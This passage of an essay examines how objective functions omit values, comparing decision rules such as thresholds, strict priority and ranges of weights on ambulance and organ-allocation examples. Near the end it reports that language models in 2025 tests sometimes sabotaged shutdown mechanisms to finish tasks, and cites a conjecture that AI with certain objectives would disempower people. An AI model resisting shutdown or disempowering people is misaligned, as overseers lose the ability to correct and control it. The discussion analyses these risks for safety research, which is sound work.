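Company is hard to measure, but it is still a result that Cora either gets or does not. Other values concern how people treat one another or who makes the decision, and a forecast of results can omit them entirely. Tasioulas builds an alternative to preference-based utilitarianism around this point, emphasizing plural values, procedures and participation.

He counts achievement, understanding, friendship and play among the elements of a good life, and justice, fairness, charity and the common good among the core components of morality. He doubts that any single idea can stand in for all of them. Human rights, for example, don't cover mercy, which nobody has a right to, or the ways environmental damage matters beyond its effects on people.

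Rights fit badly into a sum. Tasioulas asks why we should not feed a few Christians to the lions if enough bloodthirsty Romans would enjoy it. A designer could add a large penalty for violating a right, but the enjoyment of a large enough crowd would still outweigh it, as the football viewers outweighed the worker in the transmitter room.

A measure of fairness between groups can leave out dignity. Tasioulas suggests that ranking job applicants' CVs by software might be disrespectful to all of them, even if the software treats every group alike. Comparing error rates between men and women would not detect this disrespect. A count of care visits can similarly leave out relationships. Twenty visits from a carer who has known Cora for years count the same as one visit each from twenty strangers.

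In his argument about procedures, Tasioulas compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient may care only that the diagnosis is right, not whether a doctor or a machine made it. A defendant may lose something if a machine passes sentence, even if the machine is less biased and more consistent than a human judge, because a human judge is a fellow citizen who can be held to account and can give reasons the defendant understands. This seems right, but the defendant is also harmed if human judges give harsher or more erratic sentences, and Tasioulas accepts that the values have to be balanced.

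He also suggests that when several options are reasonable and none is best, leaving the choice to people lets them express and develop their characters. This is a poor reason to let a judge choose a defendant's sentence, because the choice would express the judge's character, not the defendant's.

Participation matters to Tasioulas because he thinks a good life consists largely of doing worthwhile things. A government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would give people pleasant feelings without their doing anything worthwhile. For the same reason, he thinks a universal basic income could not by itself make up for mass unemployment. It would replace wages but not the chance for people to use their skills alongside others. He values political participation because it can improve decisions and because it treats citizens as free and equal.

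### When the number changes people

So far Cora's carer has kept caring about company, whatever the software maximises, but a number can also change what she cares about. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argued in 1998 that *commensuration*, or expressing different qualities in a common unit, changes how people understand the things they compare, drawing attention to differences in amount and away from differences in kind.

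Espeland later studied American law schools with the sociologist Michael Sauder. They found that schools had moved scholarship money from students in need to applicants with high test scores, which raised the schools' places in a magazine's rankings. This is good evidence that numbers change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they change values, because a dean who still cared most about poor students might try to raise the school's ranking to protect the school.

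In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a study of day-care centres in Haifa that is harder to explain by incentives alone. Six of ten centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections there roughly doubled, and stayed high after the fine ended. One interpretation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers and came to see lateness as something they could buy. But parents may also have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and the study covered only ten centres.

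The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases in which people with rich and subtle values adopt a simplified version of them, usually a number, and let it guide them instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up walking just to reach 10,000 steps. In experiments Jordan Etkin published in 2016, people who tracked their steps walked more but enjoyed walking less. This supports part of Nguyen's account, but it doesn't show that the participants' values changed.

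Neth uses the model of omitted values to explain the harm of value capture. On this account, people maximise the simplified number, and what they really care about declines. This explanation works if their real values stay the same. But if the carer and her manager come to care only about logged tasks, neither will think that anything is getting worse, so neither will know when to stop maximising the number.

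### The case for the formula

People who decide without a formula leave things out too, and they often combine the rest badly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for crude formulas in 1979. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants to a graduate programme correlated at about 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the quality of each applicant's previous college correlated at about 0.48. Even random weights did better than the committee, as long as they had the right sign. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to consider but bad at combining it.

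Later reviews had mostly similar results. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared formulas with expert judgement across 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, experts were clearly more accurate in at most about a sixth, and the two were close in the rest. In a 2013 review by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues, predictions made by formula had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined the same kind of information in their heads.

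These studies test how well people and formulas predict a chosen result, such as grades or job performance, but not whether it was the right result to choose. For example, a formula could predict perfectly how many tasks a carer would complete and still leave out the company the carer provides.

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that using an algorithm for bail decisions could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to about 25% without jailing more people. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat bail as a prediction problem in their book *Noise*, and Tasioulas objects to this. Judges may also consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect a defendant's dependants, so some of the variation between judges may be reasonable disagreement.

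Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by checking whether the gains came at the expense of other things judges might care about, such as violent crime and racial disparities. They found that the algorithm could improve on these as well. Such checks can cover only what somebody has recorded. Still, judges may be weighing something important without weighing it well. A defendant who is jailed on Monday but would have been released on Friday can reasonably complain of inconsistency, even if both decisions were defensible.

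A published formula also makes omissions easier to find. Patients and surgeons could argue about the lung score because they could read it, and the transplant network corrected the score's points for blood type within six months.

### Adding the missing value

The most direct way to fix an omission is to measure the missing value and include it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for X, where earlier studies had found that ranking by engagement promoted hostile posts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, achievement and novelty. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, and the software scored the post by combining these labels with the weight a user placed on each value.

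The first of two experiments had 141 participants and took the weights from a questionnaire. In the second, 250 participants set the weights themselves and watched their feed change. Each participant then saw both the new feed and X's usual one, without being told which was which. People could generally identify the feed that followed their values, though less reliably when they had adjusted several values at once.

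The new feeds were also very different from the old ones. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation between the two orders (Kendall's τ) was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, about 53% of pairs of posts kept their order, barely more than the 50% expected from a random shuffle.

This is good evidence that software can take account of values that engagement leaves out. But the main test measured only whether people recognised a feed as their own, not whether they were better off with it. If a large platform adopted the method, writers would have a reason to make their posts sound caring, and the new labels would become less reliable, as clicks did (Goodhart's law). Like X's own formula, the method ignores harm to people who never see a post.

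Rights and procedures are harder to include in a total score. Suppose a council's software gives five points for holding a hearing before cutting someone's care. It will skip the hearing whenever doing so gains more than five points elsewhere, and a person who was owed a hearing may not think those gains make up for it. A designer could instead forbid any cut without a hearing, but the hearing would then limit which options the software may score rather than count toward the score.

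Participation can also be lost while its measure rises. The public consultation on giving distance more weight in the lung score drew hundreds of comments, but it opened only after the change had taken effect. An objective that measured participation by the number of comments would have scored it highly.

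## Decision rules that keep values separate

A council that forbids any cut in care without a hearing does not have to decide how many points a hearing is worth. Several other decision rules also let people choose between options without an exact exchange rate between values. The ambulance city can try them on its four policies:

| Policy | Lives saved a year | Outer-district calls reached in time |
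|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% |
| B | 88 | 58% |
| C | 80 | 80% |
| D | 20 | 85% |

### Listing the undominated options

The most cautious procedure is to delete dominated options and let a person choose from the rest. Here it deletes nothing, so the council still has to choose among all the options. Even D remains, although it gives up 60 lives for five percentage points compared with C, because an option that is strictly best on any one value cannot be dominated.

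The procedure is more useful when there are hundreds of options, as in the liver study that left the final choice to policymakers. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated seven kinds of policy on American records from 2010 and 2011, running each version 20 times. Some policies divided the country into districts, some drew circles around the donor's hospital, and one ranked most patients by a score:

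score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor's hospital

If λ is 0.01 per mile, a patient 500 miles farther away needs five more points of urgency to rank equally. If λ is zero, distance does not affect the ranking.

Each policy on such a list still contains exchange rates, such as λ, because the software has to rank patients as soon as a liver arrives. But the list can include compromises that optimizing a weighted sum of the national results would miss, whatever the weights. *An Exact Method for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in the Liver Allocation Hierarchy*, which redraws the regions for sharing livers, describes the frontier between survival and geographical equity as "generally nonconcave", so the frontier can have dents like the one that hides policy B.

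*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* reports that a similar tool helped OPTN design the lung score. Exploring the frontier did not prevent the later dispute about distance, because people who agree about the forecasts can still disagree about which policy to adopt.

### Thresholds

The city could instead require coverage of at least 50% and then save as many lives as possible. This requirement rules out A. Of the remaining three options, B saves the most lives, so the city would choose it, although no weighted sum could have selected it.

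The judgement now lies in choosing the minimum. The rule selects A if the minimum is 40% or less, B if it is above 40% and up to 58%, and C if it is above 58% and up to 80%. If the minimum is 81%, the rule selects D, under which 60 more people die each year than under C. An official who wants a particular policy can get it by proposing the right minimum.

Thresholds also imply exchange rates. By choosing B over A, the city gives up 12 lives for 18 points of coverage, or 0.67 lives per point. By choosing B over C, it refuses to give up 8 lives for another 22 points, or 0.36 lives per point. This makes sense if the first points are worth more than later ones, perhaps because residents cannot rely on a service that usually arrives late, but it is harder to justify if the threshold of 50 was chosen only because it is a round number.

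A threshold protects a value only up to the minimum. If the city can alternate between policies, the rule selects A on three days out of four and C on the fourth. This saves 95 lives and reaches exactly 50% of calls, which leaves no margin for forecast error.

*A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes two thresholds for allocating livers. The rule maximises the expected benefit of each transplant, but it does not pass over a patient likely to die soon for a small or uncertain gain to someone else. It also acts on a predicted difference only when confidence in that difference is high enough. Lin varied both thresholds in simulations, which at least shows how much the results depend on them.

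Some thresholds are less arbitrary than 50%, such as what a region could achieve without sharing organs. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that share a waiting list. Treating all patients alike can take so many organs from a region with many donors that it would do better alone. Okada therefore maximises the total benefit while requiring that sharing leaves no region worse off than it would be alone, apart from an error that can be made as small as one likes.

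### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called *lexicographic* ordering, the city ranks its values and uses a lower one only to break ties. It chooses A if lives come first and D if coverage does. Any gain in the higher value, however small, outweighs any loss in the lower one. With lives first, a policy that saves 101 people and reaches nobody in the outer district in time beats one that saves 100 and reaches everybody. Because forecasts almost never tie exactly, coverage would hardly ever affect the choice.

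An obvious repair, treating small differences as ties, can make choices circular. Suppose the city ignores differences of less than 15 lives. A and B then tie on lives, and B beats A on coverage. B and C also tie on lives, and C beats B on coverage. But A saves 20 more lives than C, so A beats C. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people's choices are circular in the same way.

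Strict priority works better when options can satisfy the higher requirement completely. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a proposal by the medical ethicist Robert Veatch to rank principles of justice above good consequences. If one such principle forbids choosing patients by race, many allocation policies comply fully. They tie on that requirement, so the choice among them depends on their consequences.

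### A range of weights

Officials who cannot agree on an exact weight may still agree on a range. In the city's formula, *w* is the weight on lives and 1 − *w* is the weight on coverage. Suppose the officials all accept that *w* is between 0.55 and 0.75.

| Policy | *w* = 0.55 | *w* = 2/3 | *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| B | 74.5 | 78.0 | 80.5 |
| C | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
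| D | 49.3 | 41.7 | 36.3 |

C beats D at every weight, so the city can discard D. Whether it should keep B depends on the rule. *Maximality* discards an option only if a single rival beats it at every weight in the range. It keeps B, because B beats A at a weight of 0.55 and beats C at 0.75. *E-admissibility* keeps only options that score highest at some weight. It discards B, because C scores highest at weights up to 2/3 and A scores highest from 2/3 upwards.

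If one weight is correct but the officials don't know which, they have a good case for discarding B, because whatever the correct weight is, some other policy is better. The case is weaker if no weight is correct. An official might then see each weight as a reasonable point of view, and B as a compromise, since no single policy is better than B from every point of view. The disagreement disappears if the city can alternate between A and C, since some mixtures of the two beat B on both values.

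Either way, A and C both remain, so someone still has to choose.

### From impossibility to uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking at all. The argument starts from theorems about populations of different sizes, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of the simplest can be illustrated with four possible worlds:

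| World | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | A million people with excellent lives, at a welfare of 100 |
| 2 | The same million at 101, and a vast number of other people at 1 |
| 3 | As many people as in world 2, all at 2 |
| 4 | As many people as in world 2, all at 3 |

World 2 seems at least as good as world 1, because the original million are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2 if there are enough extra people, because everyone in it is equally well off and nearly everyone gains. World 4 is better than world 3 for everybody. Together, these three judgements imply that world 4 is better than world 1. Yet many people think that a million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. An objective function has to reject at least one of these four judgements, because it cannot give world 4 a score that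 is both higher than world 1's and no higher than it.

Philosophers usually respond by arguing that we should give up one of the judgements. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while people disagree so much, and proposes that the system leave some comparisons open. At least two of the four must be open, because if the system accepts the first three judgements, transitivity already puts world 4 above world 1.

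The system could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has a 25% or higher chance of being violated. With a circle of *n* judgements, at least one has a chance of 1/*n* or higher.

This is a good argument against false certainty, but it gives limited help in deciding what to do. Eckersley suggests that a system uncertain which option is better might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equal, look for a better one or do research, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing still results in some placement of the ambulances. Following the more probable judgement in each pair can also fail. If each of the four judgements has a 75% chance of being right, this rule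 produces the same cycle.

The theorem also concerns choices that affect how many people will exist, and the ambulance policies barely affect that number. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other values, and conjectures that powerful systems with open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower people if those objectives are certain, but mostly will not if the objectives are uncertain. Neither conjecture has a proof.

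### Incomplete preferences and infinite priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines open comparisons with strict priority in assistance games like Russell's. Suppose an official cannot rank A and C but must pick one on a questionnaire. She uses whatever weight comes to mind, sometimes above 2/3 and sometimes below, so her answers vary. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the variation as error. If the robot is also certain of its own estimate, it will expect her to overrule it by mistake and will not let her decide.

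Benavoli and colleagues want to let people say that they cannot compare two options. A robot would learn several utility functions from such answers. They prove that the robot then never does better on all of those functions by acting alone than by deferring to a rational person. The guarantee is fairly weak, because when the person cannot compare the options, deferring may not do better than acting alone either.

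One argument for strict priority concerns switching a robot off. In tests published in 2025, language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. A designer could give a robot a bonus for obeying shutdown instructions. Suppose the bonus is 50 points and each task is worth up to 10. A robot with three tasks left can gain at most 30 points by disobeying, so it obeys. With six tasks left, it could gain up to 60, so it might disobey. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but good and bad work would then both score infinity, and the robot could not use the scores to choose between them.

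Strict priority avoids both problems. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers its tasks only when options tie. The priority has to cover instructions to keep running as well as instructions to switch off, so that the robot does not switch itself off when told to keep running.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise that risk makes strict priority difficult for most moral rules. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gave "do not kill" strict priority might refuse to drive at all. They argue that a shutdown instruction is clearer and its consequences easier to prepare for, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. That is a fair reason to begin with shutdown, but in their model the robot either obeys or does not. If it could always make obedience slightly more likely, for example by testing its off-switch again,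 it would keep doing so and never start work.

### Looking for a better option

Sometimes a closer look at a conflict reveals an option that is better on every value, so nobody has to settle it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. Once they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, they can share it without either getting less.

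The city might find something similar inside policy C. "Spread the ambulances out" could mean keeping them at the same stations all day or moving them outwards in the evening, when commuters go home. Suppose the forecast for C was an average of these two versions:

| Version of C | Lives saved a year | Outer-district calls reached in time |
|---|---|---|
| Same stations all day | 58 | 74% |
| Moved in the evening | 102 | 86% |

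The second version beats all four original policies on both values, so it wins at any weight.

London and Mohseni prove that examining one's best option more closely has a positive expected value if it takes no time or money. They assume that a person's current estimate equals the average of what she expects to find, and that she thinks versions of the option might differ. Examining them lets her choose the better version instead of accepting the average. If this takes time or money, she should stop once the expected gain is worth less than what she would spend.

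Their result about conflicting values is weaker. It shows that there is some chance of finding an option that is best on every value, provided the person's beliefs allow that such an option might exist. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and the city cannot use the result to decide how long to search.

Real searches have found improvements, however. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* reports simulations in which a redesigned score reduced deaths over three years from 7,771 to 7,679 and the average distance livers travelled from 273 nautical miles to 264, although livers for the most urgent patients travelled farther. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* (Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan, 2022) redesigns the circles within which hospitals share livers, to raise the lowest ratio of organs to patients at any transplant centre. Once such searches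 have found the available improvements, any further gain in one value again requires a loss in another.

### Whether every rule maximises something

A defender of objective functions can reply that these rules do not avoid a single objective, because some function gives the highest score to whatever the city chooses. This is trivially true for a single decision, because we can give the chosen policy 1 and the others 0. For a rule that makes many decisions, it is true only if all the choices fit one ranking and numbers can represent that ranking.

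The threshold rule passes this test. If the score is the number of lives saved, minus 1,000 when coverage is below 50%, then B scores 88, C 80, D 20 and A −900. This function is a single objective, although it is not a weighted sum.

A single score can reproduce strict priority for lives over coverage in some cases. If forecasts come in whole lives, a score of 101 × lives + coverage always puts lives first, because coverage can never add more than 100. If the number of lives can take any value on a continuous scale, no function works. Each level of lives would need its own separate stretch of the number line to fit the different levels of coverage. Each stretch would contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, but there are more possible levels of lives than fractions.

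Rules that use a range of weights can also fail by reversing the choice between two policies when a third becomes available. Suppose the city keeps the policies that are best at some weight between 0.55 and 0.75, then picks the cheapest. B is the cheapest, followed by A and then C. If only A and B are available, each is best at some weight in that range, so the city picks B. Once C becomes available, B is no longer best at any weight in that range, and the city picks A. No fixed ranking of the policies can produce both choices. London and Mohseni make the general point about a rule of this kind by the philosopher Isaac Levi.

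The defender can still treat the list of available options as part of the outcome, but then almost any behaviour counts as consistent, as it did when past options were included.

Even where the reply succeeds, knowing that both rules maximise something does not help the council choose between them, because their objective functions can behave very differently when circumstances change. Suppose a bridge closes, so that B would save only 60 lives and C only 50, while A still saves 100. A weighted sum with *w* at 0.6 chose C before the closure and now chooses A. The threshold rule still chooses B, which saves 40 fewer lives than A in exchange for 18 more points of coverage. That may be right if residents of the outer district are owed a minimum service, but it is a terrible decision if 50% was only a rough target.

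Weights can also set the rate at which one value trades for another without determining how much of each to choose. When the city can alternate between A and C, the threshold rule selects the mixture that reaches exactly 50% of calls. At *w* = 2/3, every mixture of A and C scores 80, so a weighted sum permits that mixture without singling it out. Okada's problem is similar, since mixtures of policies with fixed priorities can produce every achievable result, and the regions' minimums help determine which mixture to use.

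Engineers use this connection when they train AI systems under a limit. The software maximises a weighted sum, but it raises the weight on harm when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University trained a language model this way, with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and compared it with models trained on several fixed weights. Extreme fixed weights improved one score but worsened the other, and a moderate fixed weight also did worse than the adjustable one. But the limit applied to average harm, so very safe answers to most prompts could offset a dangerous answer to one.

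Ted Moskovitz and colleagues used limits for a different purpose the same year. They trained a dialogue model on several proxies for good conversation, each of which stopped tracking quality once training raised it too far. So they tried to keep each proxy within the range where it still tracked quality, again by adjusting the weights during training, and the resulting conversations scored better on their evaluation. They needed a separate measure of quality to find those limits.
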